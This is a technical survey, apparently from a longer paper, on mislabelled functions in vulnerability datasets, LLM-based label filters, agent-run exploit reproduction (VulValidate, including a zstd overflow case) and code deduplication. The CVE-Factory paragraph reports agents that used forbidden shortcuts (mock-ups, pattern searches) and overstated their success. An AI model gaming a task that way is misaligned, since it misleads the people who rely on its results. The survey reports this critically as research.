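| Untouched | In the same file as the fix, but unchanged (at most 20 per file) | 93% | 92% |
| Fixed | The repaired version of a vulnerable function | 6% | 6% |
| Added by the fix | A new function that the commit introduced | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Patched later | A repaired version that a later CVE fix changed again | 0.6% | 0.5% |

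The last group is small only because most of the safe functions are untouched ones. In the paired C/C++ version of VulSpot, every safe function is a repaired one, and 9% of them were patched again for a later CVE. Some of that 9% may still have been vulnerable when they were added to the dataset as safe.

A single `clean` flag excludes low-tier labels, functions with contradictory labels, functions that were patched later, and supposed fixes that only change comments.

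Ouchebara and Dupont had not audited the tiers by hand at release, and list this as future work. PrimeVul's label accuracy of 86–92% is the nearest available estimate for the high tier, but it comes from older commits and a different mix of projects. There is no comparable figure for the medium and low tiers, so for now the tiers rank the labels but have no measured error rates.

### How CleanVul scores changes

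Rules like these use only the number of changed functions and the names in two short texts. A language model can also read the code, so it can recognise when a change only renames something. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case in BigVul, where a renamed Chromium method was labelled as a resource-management flaw.

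In *CleanVul*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find security fixes that have no CVE. They collected 5.35 million commits from GitHub and searched them for security keywords, which left 43,029 changed functions, 61% of them in Java and only 13% in C or C++. Many of these changes were unrelated to security. One commit matched on the word "attack" in its message, but it changed the rules of a game about besieging towns. In a random sample of 487 changes that the team labelled by hand, only 28.7% fixed a vulnerability.

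The first filter removes test code, which it recognises by file and function names. In an earlier sample of 136 unrelated changes, 41% had been changes to tests. The language model then receives the old and new versions of each remaining function, the commit message and the other functions that the commit changed. It returns a score from 0 (unrelated to fixing a vulnerability) to 4 (clearly focused on fixing one), and the minimum score determines how strict the dataset is:

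| Minimum score | Functions kept | Correct | Real fixes kept (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,518 | 43.1% | 93% |
| 3 | 8,198 | 90.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 6,368 | 97.3% | 50% |

(The published accuracy figures for a minimum score of 2 contradict each other.)

The last column is calculated from the other figures. If 28.7% of the 43,029 changes are real fixes, there are about 12,300 of them. At a minimum score of 3, CleanVul keeps about 7,400 of them and loses roughly two in five.

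The 90.6% accuracy was probably measured on only around 90 functions from the sample of 487, because only about a fifth of the changes score 3 or more. This gives a 95% interval of about 83–95%. Without the simple test filter, accuracy at the same threshold falls to 76.5%.

The labels also depend on the model and prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared five models on a separate set of 775 changes labelled by hand (kappa 0.681). GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.82, and the other four, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 0.71 and 0.76. GPT-4's F1 fell to 0.75 when it answered yes or no instead of giving a score, and to 0.78 when the prompt left out the other changed functions. Leaving out the commit message lowered it by only 0.01. A current model would probably do better than these older ones, but it would also produce a different dataset.

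### TitanVul and its three model roles

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui et al., 2025) introduces TitanVul, a dataset built by filtering seven existing ones, including BigVul, DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CleanVul. A language model plays three roles in turn. The "Auditor" reads the code change, the commit message and the weakness label, and gives evidence for or against the change being a security fix. The "Critic" looks for mistakes in that assessment. The "Consensus" role weighs the assessment and the critique and returns a score from 0 to 3.

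In one of the paper's examples, a change only converts a variable to a different type. The Auditor accepted it as the fix for a use-after-free, but the Critic objected that a type conversion does not affect when the program releases memory. The Consensus score was 1, meaning unclear.

The seven datasets held 304,726 pairs of old and new functions. Removing duplicate pairs and pairs with two identical versions left about 101,000, and the final dataset has 38,548. In the later version of the paper, Li, Bui and colleagues report that six researchers checked 400 random pairs and accepted 94% (95% interval 91–96%).

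The researchers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.424. When nearly all labels are correct, raters often agree by chance, which lowers kappa. If two raters each accept 94% of the pairs, this kappa means they gave the same answer on about 93.5% of them. Fewer than 3% of the pairs would have been rejected by both raters, and about 9% by at least one. The error rate is therefore low by either count, but the raters often disagreed about which pairs were wrong.

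A TitanVul pair is valid if it represents a genuine vulnerability that matches its CVE description or commit message. This definition is easier to meet than that of Ding and colleagues, which excludes flaws spread across several functions.

### Filtering BigVul block by block

In *Towards Higher Quality Software Vulnerability Data Using LLM-based Patch Filtering*, Dil, Chen and Damevski (2025) use a language model to judge each hunk, a continuous block of changed lines, separately. They first prompt the model to explain what the hunk does. They then give it this explanation and the description of the vulnerability, and prompt it to judge whether the hunk fixes the vulnerability and to state its confidence. They run both steps three times and keep the answer with the highest confidence.

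Dil and colleagues had no reliable vulnerability data labelled by hunk, so they tested the method on 1,093 hunks from Herbold and colleagues' dataset of fixes for ordinary Java bugs. Llama 3 reached an accuracy of 75% and GPT-4o 74%, compared with 54% for always answering "no". GPT-4o found 77% of the hunks that the dataset marks as fixes. The true figure may be higher, because the dataset's label was wrong for 29 of the 30 missed fixes that Dil and colleagues examined.

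Applying the filter to BigVul lowered the share of functions labelled vulnerable from 6.2% to 4.4%, so the filter removed about 29% of the vulnerable labels. The filter probably leaves many errors in place. Even if every label it removed was wrong, the share of correct labels would rise only from the 39% that Risse and colleagues found to about 55%.

Dil and colleagues relabel the rejected functions as safe instead of deleting them. This keeps the dataset the same size, but if the filter wrongly rejects a vulnerable function, that function becomes a safe example, which is worse than losing it. Detectors trained on the filtered data had 7–9% higher precision and 3–8% lower recall. The test data had gone through the same filter, so some of the precision gain may only reflect agreement with the filter.

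### Combined filters

*ReposVul* (2024) combines language models with static analysis. The static analysis step links a file to the fix only if a tool reports a vulnerability in the old version and the commit changed the flagged code. Because ReposVul selects whole files, it can keep flaws that span several functions, but the static analysis tools miss many vulnerabilities.

A yes-or-no filter must also label a fix even when the fix does not clearly show what was wrong. *Mono* (2025) puts such "undecidable" patches in a separate category. Its filter marked 31% of MegaVul, another dataset built from CVE fixes, as mislabelled and a further 16% as undecidable.

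More recent work merges several sources. *Beyond True or False* (2026) combines three filtered datasets, PrimeVul, ReposVul and R2Vul, into a set of 5,078 CVEs, so a vulnerability that one filter dropped can still come in through another dataset. *TitanCA* (2026), from the project behind CleanVul and TitanVul, describes a larger dataset of over 342,000 "likely" vulnerability samples, which includes synthetic code as well as real disclosures.

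### Small datasets checked by hand

SVEN, whose labels were checked by hand, is the main alternative to automatic filtering. Its labels are 94% accurate, close to the 92% for PrimeVul's NVD rule, but it has only 417 vulnerable functions in C or C++ and 386 in Python. These functions cover nine weakness types, compared with 140 in PrimeVul.

BenchVul, the test set Li, Bui and colleagues built to accompany TitanVul, shows how hard it is to widen the range of weakness types by hand. They wanted 50 vulnerable functions for each of 21 types, with each flaw recognisable from the function alone. Filtering and manual review left only 190 real examples, including just one of CWE-863 (incorrect authorization). A language model wrote the other 860. Seven researchers later judged 253 of 275 sampled pairs (92%) correct.

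### One commit under each filter

Suppose a commit to the packet library from the earlier examples changes five functions in three files. The CVE description mentions a buffer overflow in `read_name`, and the commit message is "Fix buffer overflows in read_name and read_title".

| Function | File | Change | Vulnerable before? | PrimeVul | VulSpot | Language model (likely result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
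| `read_name` | `packet.c` | Adds a missing bounds check | Yes | Kept | High | Kept |
| `read_title` | `packet.c` | Adds a missing bounds check | Yes | Dropped | Low | Kept |
| `parse_packet` | `packet.c` | Handles the new error code | No | Dropped | Dropped | Uncertain |
| `read_header` | `header.c` | Adds a missing bounds check | Yes | Dropped | Medium | Kept |
| `print_stats` | `stats.c` | Prints kilobytes instead of bytes | No | Dropped | Medium | Dropped |

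The standard recipe would label all five functions vulnerable, and three of those labels would be correct. PrimeVul keeps one correct label and misses the other two vulnerable functions. If the CVE description had not named `read_name`, PrimeVul would have dropped the whole commit.

VulSpot keeps all three flaws but also labels `print_stats` vulnerable, and puts it in a higher tier than `read_title`. The `clean` flag makes the labels for this commit worse, because it removes `read_title` and keeps `print_stats`.

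A language model would probably recognise the three missing checks and reject the change of units. `parse_packet` is harder to classify because its change is part of the fix, but the function did not contain the flaw. CleanVul prompts the model to judge whether a change is focused on fixing vulnerabilities, so a high score would be defensible. Dil and colleagues prompt it about the flaw in the CVE description, which mentions only `read_name`. The model might therefore reject the checks in `read_title` and `read_header`, and both functions would be labelled safe.

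### Accuracy, coverage, cost and bias

| Dataset | Filter | Vulnerable functions | Labels accepted | 95% interval | Functions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | One-function rule | 6,968 (both rules) | 86% | 74–93% | 50 |
| PrimeVul | NVD rule | 6,968 (both rules) | 92% | 81–97% | 50 |
| VulSpot (C/C++) | Confidence tiers | 15,932 | Not audited | – | – |
| CleanVul | Model score of 3 or 4 | 8,198 | 90.6% | 83–95% | about 90 |
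| TitanVul | Three model roles | 38,548 | 94% | 91–96% | 400 |
| SVEN | Manual review | 803 | 94% | 84–98% | 50 |

These figures do not show which filter is most accurate, because the intervals overlap and the checkers used different definitions of a correct label. The datasets' own builders reported the audits behind every figure except SVEN's, which comes from a different team. All the figures cover only the vulnerable labels.

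Rules take very little compute and always give the same result, so VulSpot can update itself every month. Language models take more compute. TitanVul uses three model roles for each pair, and Dil and colleagues' method uses six prompts for each hunk. A language model's results can also vary between runs, so dataset builders who use one should publish the scores along with the labels. Manual review takes by far the most effort of the three approaches.

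Filters also change which vulnerabilities a dataset contains. PrimeVul's rules and VulSpot's high tier both favour small fixes, although VulSpot's users can compare a detector's results on the high and medium tiers to see how much this matters. Language models accept fixes of any size but probably favour those with an obvious purpose, such as an added bounds check, over subtle repairs with vague commit messages. A test set filtered in either way may therefore overstate how well a detector handles complicated flaws. Dataset builders can reduce this risk by adding a small, hand-checked sample of fixes that span several functions and reporting the detector's score on it separately.

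## Checking labels by running the code

Auditors who read the same function often disagree about its label, partly because reading a function in isolation rarely shows whether a suspected flaw is real. Running the program can settle many of these cases. For example, if an overlong name makes the old version of `read_name` write past its buffer, and the repaired version rejects the same name, the flaw existed and the repair worked.

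A test like this needs a working copy of the old program, an input that triggers the flaw, and a way to detect the fault. Faults can be hard to detect because a program that overwrites a byte of memory often keeps running normally. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks for errors such as invalid memory access. AddressSanitizer, for example, reports writes outside a buffer, along with the chain of function calls that led to them.

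VulValidate, which Zhang and Chen released in October 2026, runs such tests with language-model agents. The agents attacked all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, whereas the manual audits had covered at most 100 functions per dataset.

### Earlier work: ARVO and CVE-Factory

Reproducing a flaw is easier when an input that triggers it already exists. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously runs more than 1,000 open-source programs on generated inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and stores the inputs that cause crashes. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) used these inputs in *ARVO* to reproduce 6,138 flaws in 311 projects. Their main difficulty was rebuilding the old programs, which depend on outdated libraries and on downloads that have since moved. In a random sample of 100 flaws, OSS-Fuzz's own tool reproduced 37 and ARVO reproduced 81.

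ARVO also finds the fixing commit by searching the project's history for the first version that no longer crashes. This exposed some bad records, including a buffer overflow for which OSS-Fuzz had listed a change to a README file as the fix. The real repair came nearly two years later. But a crash can disappear because someone changed the compiler settings or the test program. Mei and colleagues estimate that 89.4% of the commits ARVO finds are real fixes.

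Most CVEs come without a triggering input. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to build a complete test case from the CVE record, which takes 48 minutes on average. The agents reported success on 499 of 554 CVEs, but 187 of those 499 failed a manual check. In 94 cases the agents had written a mock-up instead of using the real program, although for 42 of them the real source was unavailable. In others, the test only searched the source code for a pattern instead of running an attack. The instructions had forbidden both shortcuts. After excluding CVEs that nobody could have reproduced, Luo and colleagues report a verified success rate of 66.2%.

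A test that runs, or even crashes, is weak evidence of a vulnerability by itself. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) counts a vulnerability as confirmed only if the result matches the particular CVE, a harmless control input does not produce that result, and the patched version behaves differently. VulValidate must also establish which function is at fault.

### VulValidate's six stages

The agent in this study was Claude Opus 5, running in the coding tool Claude Code. For each function it works through six stages:

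1. Rebuild the old program. The agent finds the fixing commit in the project's repository and takes the version just before it as the vulnerable one. It restores the matching libraries and compiler inside a container, which is an isolated software environment, or inside a virtual machine if the code needs a particular kernel. It also compares the dataset's copy of the function with the original, since some copies are incomplete.

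2. Plan the attack. Using the fix, the surrounding code and the CVE record, the agent writes down the suspected cause, the conditions that should trigger it and the tool that should detect it. If possible, it attacks the whole program through a public interface. Otherwise it compiles the function with the code it depends on and calls it from a small test program, called a harness.

3. Search for a trigger. After each attempt the agent checks how far the input got. If it never reached the function, the agent changes the input or the entry point. If the function ran but the suspicious line did not, it changes the conditions. If the line ran and nothing showed up, it may need a different detection tool.

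4. Compare the two versions. The agent runs the same attack on the vulnerable and the repaired program.

5. Save the evidence. The agent packages the source code, inputs, logs and failed attempts, then repeats the experiment in a fresh container to make sure that it works without the original workspace.

6. Decide the outcome, using fixed criteria.

Zhang and Chen write the comparison in stage 4 as

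$$y_v = O(d[f_v], x, e), \qquad y_f = O(d[f_f], x, e),$$

where $f_v$ and $f_f$ are the vulnerable and fixed versions of the function, $d$ is the program that calls it, $x$ is the input and $e$ is the environment. $O$ is the oracle, meaning the rule that decides whether a security fault occurred. Only the version of the code should differ between the two runs. For a memory error the oracle can be a sanitizer report, but a missing permission check produces no crash, so the oracle has to test whether the program allowed something that it should have refused.

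### What confirms a label and what rejects it

To confirm a label, the agent has to run the complete historical function and observe a real defect. It must also show that the labelled function caused the defect, because a sanitizer may report a fault in one function that another function caused. The defect doesn't have to match the CVE or disappear after the fix.

Rejecting a label takes more evidence. The attack must find no defect that the function causes, and it must pass seven checks:

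| Check | Evidence required | Error that it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Measured execution | Replay script, exit codes and complete logs | The agent describes a run that never happened |
| Function execution | A trace or coverage record of the labelled function | The input never reaches the function |
| Attack input | A saved input aimed at the suspected flaw | The agent tries only ordinary inputs |
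| Relevant oracle | A tool that can observe this kind of defect | A memory checker is used to look for a permission flaw |
| Search scope | Entry points, value ranges, time limits and reason for stopping | A brief search passes for a thorough one |
| Complete source | Comparison with the function in the original repository | The dataset's copy lacks the faulty lines |
| Patch execution | Proof that the disputed line or branch ran | The function runs but skips the relevant part |

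Even these checks are not enough without a reason, based on the source code, why the original label is wrong. An existing guard might already handle the dangerous input, for instance. With the checks as $C_1$ to $C_7$ and the reason as $R$, the rule is

$$N_{\text{corr}} = \left( \bigwedge_{j=1}^{7} C_j \right) \wedge R,$$

which means that all eight conditions must hold. Zhang and Chen call this outcome a label correction. If the attack ran but the evidence supports neither a confirmation nor a correction, the function stays undecided. A fourth outcome covers functions for which the agent never got a usable run, often because the old program would not build.

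### Why a failed attack does not show that code is safe

The rule is strict because an attack can fail for many reasons even when the code is flawed. Suppose the developers of `read_name` had written the check as `len > cap` instead of `len >= cap`. The function would then overflow the buffer only when the name is exactly as long as the buffer, and only by one byte, the closing zero. If the length is a 16-bit number chosen at random, each attempt has a 1 in 65,536 chance of hitting that value. After 10,000 attempts, there is still an 86% chance of having missed the flaw. Without a sanitizer, even an input that triggers the overflow might have no visible effect.

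Zhang and Chen found similar failures in their data. BigVul's copy of one function contains only 23 of the original 129 lines, and the invalid memory access is in the missing lines, so the copy compiles and runs without errors. In two other BigVul cases, the attack reached the labelled function but never entered the branch that the fix changed.

A correction that meets all eight conditions still applies only to the suspected flaw under the circumstances tested. However, the corrected datasets label the corrected functions "safe", even though some may contain a different flaw that nobody has looked for.

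### One zstd commit, four labels

The tangled zstd fix for CVE-2019-11922, described earlier, shows how the method works on real code. The commit changed four functions, and BigVul labels all of them vulnerable.

When a program compresses data with zstd, it supplies a buffer for the result. The library writes several small tables into this buffer, and if every entry in a table is the same, it stores the table as a single byte. The function `ZSTD_buildCTable` wrote that byte without checking for space. The library had checked the remaining space once, before writing the tables. If one table ended on the buffer's last byte and the next was stored as a single byte, the function wrote that byte just past the end of the buffer.

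In Collet's *zstd_compress_sequences.c*, a later version of the source file, the missing check comes directly before the write:

```c
/* the missing capacity check */
RETURN_ERROR_IF(dstCapacity==0, dstSize_tooSmall, "not enough space");
/* the one-byte write */
*op = codeTable[0];
```

The agent needed three rounds to trigger the overflow. Its first harness contained the faulty write, so AddressSanitizer reported an error even though no zstd code had run. The harness was a mock-up like those that misled CVE-Factory's agents, but the call chain showed that the error came from the harness, so the agent did not count the result as evidence.

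In the second round, it called the real library with 40 kinds of input at compression levels 1 to 19, looking for a buffer size at which one table would end exactly on the last byte. In the third round, it chose an input of 40 records with equal match lengths, which made zstd store the next table, for match lengths, as a single byte with no space left in the buffer.

The old version wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer. Given the same input, the repaired version returned a destination-too-small error. AddressSanitizer reported the write inside `ZSTD_buildCTable`. The test gave the same result in a fresh container.

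| Function | Change in the commit | Result of the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ZSTD_buildCTable` | Capacity check | Writes outside the buffer | Confirmed |
| `ZSTD_compressSequences_internal` | Debugging message | Calls the faulty function but causes no fault itself | Corrected |
| `ZSTD_encodeSequences` | Debugging message | Runs three times in each version without a fault | Corrected |
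| `ZSTD_encodeSequences_body` | Debugging message | Runs three times in each version without a fault | Corrected |

The second function appears in the overflow's call chain, directly above `ZSTD_buildCTable`, but Zhang and Chen do not consider that enough to conclude that it is at fault. It ran 12 times in each version, including three passes through the changed line, and caused no fault.

The weakness label is doubtful too. BigVul lists the flaw as CWE-362, a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations). NVD's *CVE-2019-11922 Detail* (2019) also describes it as a race condition. But the overflow the agent triggered comes from a missing capacity check and depends on the input and the buffer size.

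The full CVE record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2019) republishes, contains both labels. Facebook, which maintains zstd, chose CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write), while the NVD's analysts chose CWE-362 (race condition). VulValidate confirms only that the function is vulnerable and does not change the weakness label. A model trained on the confirmed function to predict weakness types would therefore still learn to classify a missing bounds check as a race condition.

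### Results for 35,849 functions

The outcomes differ greatly between the three datasets:

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 4,412 (40.5%) | 5,537 (92.2%) | 10,561 (55.7%) | 20,510 (57.2%) |
| Corrected | 4,730 (43.4%) | 87 (1.4%) | 2,002 (10.6%) | 6,819 (19.0%) |
| Undecided | 1,480 (13.6%) | 374 (6.2%) | 6,127 (32.3%) | 7,981 (22.3%) |
| Not measured | 278 (2.6%) | 6 (0.1%) | 255 (1.3%) | 539 (1.5%) |
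| All functions | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |
| Possible share of correct labels | 40.5–56.6% | 92.2–98.6% | 55.7–89.4% | 57.2–81.0% |

The last row assumes that the agent's decisions are right. Its lower figure counts every undecided or unmeasured label as wrong, and its upper figure counts them all as correct.

The result supports the PrimeVul builders' own estimate that 86–92% of the labels are correct, and suggests that PrimeVul's two strict rules work. BigVul is again the least accurate of the three datasets. The low end of its range is just above the 39% that Risse and colleagues accepted, and the high end is just above the 54% that Croft and colleagues accepted.

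DiverseVul is the hardest to judge because a third of its functions have no decision. Among the rest, 84% of the labels are confirmed, well above the 60% and 65% from the two manual audits. This is probably because rejecting a label takes more evidence than confirming one, so many wrong labels end up undecided. If the 65% figure were exactly right, only about a quarter of the undecided functions would be vulnerable.

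The audit took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost USD 60,000, or roughly USD 1.70 per function. At that price, checking a dataset with 7,000 vulnerable functions would cost about USD 12,000. Checking it by hand would take 3,500 hours. Others can replay the saved experiments without paying for the agent again.

### How reliable the decisions are

Zhang and Chen reviewed a random sample of 581 confirmations and corrections by hand. Two reviewers examined the code, inputs and logs without seeing the agent's decisions. They judged each case separately, then settled their disagreements.

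| Dataset | Confirmations supported | Corrections supported |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 92 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| PrimeVul | 91 of 100 | 75 of 81 |
| DiverseVul | 90 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

The reviewers contradicted 12 of the 581 decisions and found too little evidence for another 24. In one PrimeVul case, the fault occurred in a calling function before the labelled function received the input. In a DiverseVul case, the agent rejected the label although the function overflowed both before and after the fix.

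Zhang and Chen removed these 36 functions from the training data, but similar errors must remain among the functions nobody reviewed. If the sample is representative, about 1,900 of the 20,510 confirmations lack adequate support.

The reviewers were the two authors, who had helped write the criteria. Hiding the agent's decisions from them reduces the risk of bias but does not make the review independent. They also relied on evidence the agent had collected, so they could judge whether it justified a correction but might not notice a flaw the agent had failed to trigger.

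Two human teams had earlier labeled some of the same functions by hand. The agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of 92 BigVul functions (kappa 0.55) and 68 of 87 DiverseVul functions (kappa 0.50), and with Croft and colleagues on 43 of 63 BigVul functions (kappa 0.36). The two teams also agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.55. The kappa of 0.36 could be partly due to chance because it comes from only 63 functions.

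In 11 of the 20 disagreements with Croft and colleagues, the agent rejected a label that they had accepted. For ten of these, Zhang and Chen recorded a cause in the commit, such as a large refactoring or a change to test code. In one case, the agent rejected a BigVul label that both human teams considered correct.

The DiverseVul comparison may not be a good guide to the rest of that dataset. The agent rejected 28 of the 100 labels in Risse and colleagues' sample, but only 10.6% across DiverseVul. A random sample would almost never differ this much from the full dataset by chance. The gap may exist partly because Zhang and Chen took the decisions for this comparison from a separate log of what their own runs had established.

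Each decision also comes from a single run of one model. Another run might find a trigger the first missed, or attribute the vulnerability to a different function. Nobody has measured how often this would happen. Repeating a few hundred audits would give an estimate for under $1,000.

### Using the corrected labels

With these labels, an attacker may be unable to reach a confirmed defect, and that defect may not be the one that was reported. ARVO allows a similar mismatch because it does not require the reproduced crash to match the original in type and location.

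A confirmed defect can also survive the fix. In paired evaluation, the detector has to tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version, so a pair is mislabeled if the "repaired" version still contains the defect. Dataset builders should therefore keep only pairs in which the fault disappears after the fix when the data is meant for paired evaluation.

The corrected release leaves out the 8,520 functions that were undecided or not measured, nearly a quarter of the total. Leaving them out may favour flaws that are easy to trigger. Confirming a buffer overflow takes one bad input and a sanitizer, while confirming a race condition may also take exact timing. When Mei and colleagues tried ARVO on 100 Linux kernel reports, 20 of the programs built and ran but did not crash, mostly because the flaws were race conditions. A detector tested only on confirmed functions might therefore score better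 than it would on the full range of real flaws.

Zhang and Chen keep the records of the undecided functions, so builders can check for this effect. Builders can compare the weakness types, projects and function lengths in the confirmed and undecided groups, and look for a type that is much more common among the undecided. They could then manually audit a random sample of undecided functions to estimate how many real vulnerabilities the release omits.

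The audit is also one-sided, because the agents never attacked most of the functions labelled safe. After deduplication, the merged release has 521,701 of these and 15,890 labelled vulnerable. Testing all the functions labelled safe at the same price would cost almost $900,000.

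## Finding duplicated code and splitting the data

Of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable that Zhang and Chen audited, only 30,980 are distinct byte for byte, and only 25,807 are distinct when comments and spacing are ignored. If one copy of a function goes into the training set and another into the test set, a detector can classify the second correctly by memorizing the first. This is a common form of data leakage, in which information about the test set reaches the model during training. To prevent it, dataset builders have to find related functions, decide which to delete, and keep the rest of each related group on the same side of the split.

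### Four types of clone

Software engineers call copied code fragments clones. Croft and colleagues use the standard division into four types:

| Type | How the copies differ | Example for `read_name` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only in spacing, layout and comments | Someone re-indents the function |
| 2 | Also in names and literal values | Someone renames `dst` to `out` |
| 3 | Also in a few added, removed or changed statements | A developer adds the bounds check |
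| 4 | In their whole text, although they do the same job | A loop copies the bytes instead of `memcpy` |

Most repaired functions are type-3 clones of their vulnerable versions, because a typical fix changes only a few statements.

Croft and colleagues examined 30 groups of clones from each of their four datasets and found three main causes of duplication in the real-world code. Datasets collect several versions of the same function as a project develops. Programmers write small functions that are nearly alike, such as one that starts a process and one that stops it. They also copy functions into other files under new names.

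### Finding exact copies

Type-1 clones are easy to find with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short number. In one pass through the data, the builder strips the spacing (and preferably the comments) from every function, hashes what remains, and groups the functions with equal hashes. Ouchebara and Dupont removed exact duplicates from VulSpot this way, ignoring whitespace. But renaming a single variable changes the hash, so the method misses every other type of clone.

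The amount of duplication a study reports depends heavily on its method. Li and colleagues found that only 0.08% of BigVul's entries were duplicates, because they required both the old and new versions of a function to match those in another entry. *BioDefect* (2026), which introduces a dataset of bioinformatics software faults, reports that up to 12.7% of BigVul's entries are duplicates. Croft and colleagues found that 17% of BigVul's functions resemble another function with the same label.

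### Finding near-duplicates

To find copies with small edits, a program needs a measure of similarity. A common choice is the Jaccard similarity of two sets, which is the number of elements they share divided by the number of distinct elements in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

For VulSpot, Ouchebara and Dupont split each function into tokens (names, numbers, operators and brackets) and treat every run of five tokens as one element. They link two functions if their similarity is at least 0.8.

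Two 120-token functions might differ in only one token, somewhere in the middle. Each has 116 five-token sequences, assumed for simplicity to be all different. The changed token appears in five of them, so the functions share 111 of their 116 + 5 = 121 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.92. If the change from `>` to `>=` repairs an overflow, the vulnerable function and its repaired version count as near-duplicates.

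Many repairs add code instead. If a fix inserts $k$ tokens at one point in the middle of a function with $n$ tokens, the similarity is $(n-8)/(n+k)$. The short function `read_name` has 39 tokens and its bounds check adds 10, so the similarity is 31/49, or 0.63, and the search misses the pair. If the same check were added to a function of at least 80 tokens, the similarity would still meet the threshold. Renaming a variable can lower the similarity even more in a short function. Changing `dst` to `out` throughout `read_name` lowers it to 0.40, although the function's behavior doesn't change.

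Comparing every pair of VulSpot's 503,332 functions would take about 127 billion comparisons. MinHash avoids most of them. It hashes all the sequences in a function and keeps only the smallest value. Every sequence in two functions' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and their minima match only if both contain that sequence. The probability of a match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with, say, 128 different hash functions gives 128 values per function, and the share of matching values estimates the similarity.

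The program then sorts the values into $b$ bands of $r$ values each and compares only functions that agree on at least one whole band. The chance of this is

$$1 - (1 - J^r)^b.$$

With 16 bands of eight values, the search considers about 95% of the pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and only 6% of those with a similarity of 0.5. It would almost never miss the pair with a similarity of 0.92.

Croft and colleagues used a different tool, which Allamanis built for whole files and described in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018). It compares only names and literal values and ignores their order. Two files match if their sets of names and literals have a similarity above 0.8 and the similarity is also above 0.7 when every repeated token is counted. Allamanis inspected 200 matches and found no false ones, though whole files are easier to match than functions.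 The two similarities between `read_name` and its repaired version are 0.90 and 0.83, so this tool matches the pair, which the five-token search misses.

Neither method reliably finds type-4 clones, which share too little text. A dataset builder should therefore read some pairs just above and just below the threshold before relying on either method.

### Which copies to delete

Deleting an exact copy with the same label is usually harmless because the copy adds no new information. Deleting every near-duplicate would do more damage because it would remove one half of many pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. These pairs are the hardest examples in a dataset and the most useful for teaching a detector to tell flawed code from sound code. Croft and colleagues avoided this problem by treating similar functions as duplicates only if they had the same label.

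The better approach is to delete exact copies, keep near-duplicates, and put all related functions on the same side of the split. The vulnerable and repaired versions of `read_name` are then either both in the training set or both in the test set.

Allamanis suggests another way to handle copies, which is to keep them but reduce their weight. If the function in entry $i$ appears $c_i$ times in the dataset, that entry gets the weight $w_i = 1/c_i$. The average of a loss or score $f$ over all entries, copies included, is then

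$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \, f(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Ten copies of a function together then count as much as one function without copies. This keeps small variations that may help the model learn, but it does not remove copies shared between training and test data.

### Four ways to split a dataset

| Split | What stays on one side | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by function | Only the function itself | Repaired versions, other copies, later vulnerabilities |
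| Random, by commit | All functions from one commit | Copies in other commits, later vulnerabilities |
| By project | All functions from one project | Code that projects share, later vulnerabilities |
| Chronological, by commit | All functions from one commit, with older commits in training | Old code that reappears in newer commits |

Random splits by function leak the most. When Ouchebara and Dupont tried one on VulSpot's C and C++ data, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in the training set. For 50% of the vulnerable test functions, that near-duplicate was their own repaired version. Since only 80% of functions go into training, this means roughly 63% of all vulnerable functions count as near-duplicates of their repair.

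A repaired version in the training set doesn't necessarily raise the score, because it has the opposite label. A detector that remembers it may wrongly classify the vulnerable version as safe. The 57% is therefore the share of test functions that are not new to the model, and it doesn't measure how far off the score is.

Splitting by commit keeps these pairs together and reduced the share to 16%. The remaining 16% is more than the difference between 57% and 50% because some functions resemble both their own repaired version and a function from another commit. Developers often apply the same fix in several commits. *BioDefect* describes a case in Devign where two commits for one CVE ended up on opposite sides of the split. VulSpot's builders drop the copies of Linux kernel fixes that maintainers make for older releases when the dataset already contains the main version.

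Splitting the data by project tests whether a detector works on an unfamiliar codebase. It reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, because projects copy code from each other. In a large collection of Java files, Allamanis found that 24.1% of the test files had a near-duplicate in the training set under a random split and 8.9% under a split by project.

Chronological splits come closest to real use, where a detector learns from known flaws and must then find new ones. PrimeVul uses such a split. However, a function written years ago can reappear almost unchanged in a recent commit, so dataset builders still have to search for near-duplicates. VulSpot's chronological split leaves a function out of the test or validation set if a near-duplicate is already in an earlier part. This removed 4,517 functions, about 415 of them vulnerable. VulSpot's own search found no near-duplicates in training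 for the remaining test functions.

The split also affects which projects a detector is tested on. The Linux kernel supplies 78% of the vulnerable functions in VulSpot's chronological C/C++ test set. The test set for unseen projects has only 1,635 vulnerable functions, so it can't include the kernel, which has about 12,000. A detector that does well on kernel code could therefore score much better on the chronological test than on unseen projects, so it makes sense to report both scores.

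None of these splits accounts for the data a language model was pretrained on. *JavaVulBench* (2026) divides its test set for each model into CVEs published before and after the model's training cutoff. For the most capable models, up to 59% of the chronological test set predates the cutoff. In a sample of 200 functions, the four strongest models had a higher F1 on the newer CVEs alone than on the whole sample, which gives no sign that memorisation raised their scores. But the older CVEs may be harder, which could hide such an effect. VulSpot's monthly releases offer a simpler check, because their newest vulnerabilities postdate the training of existing models.

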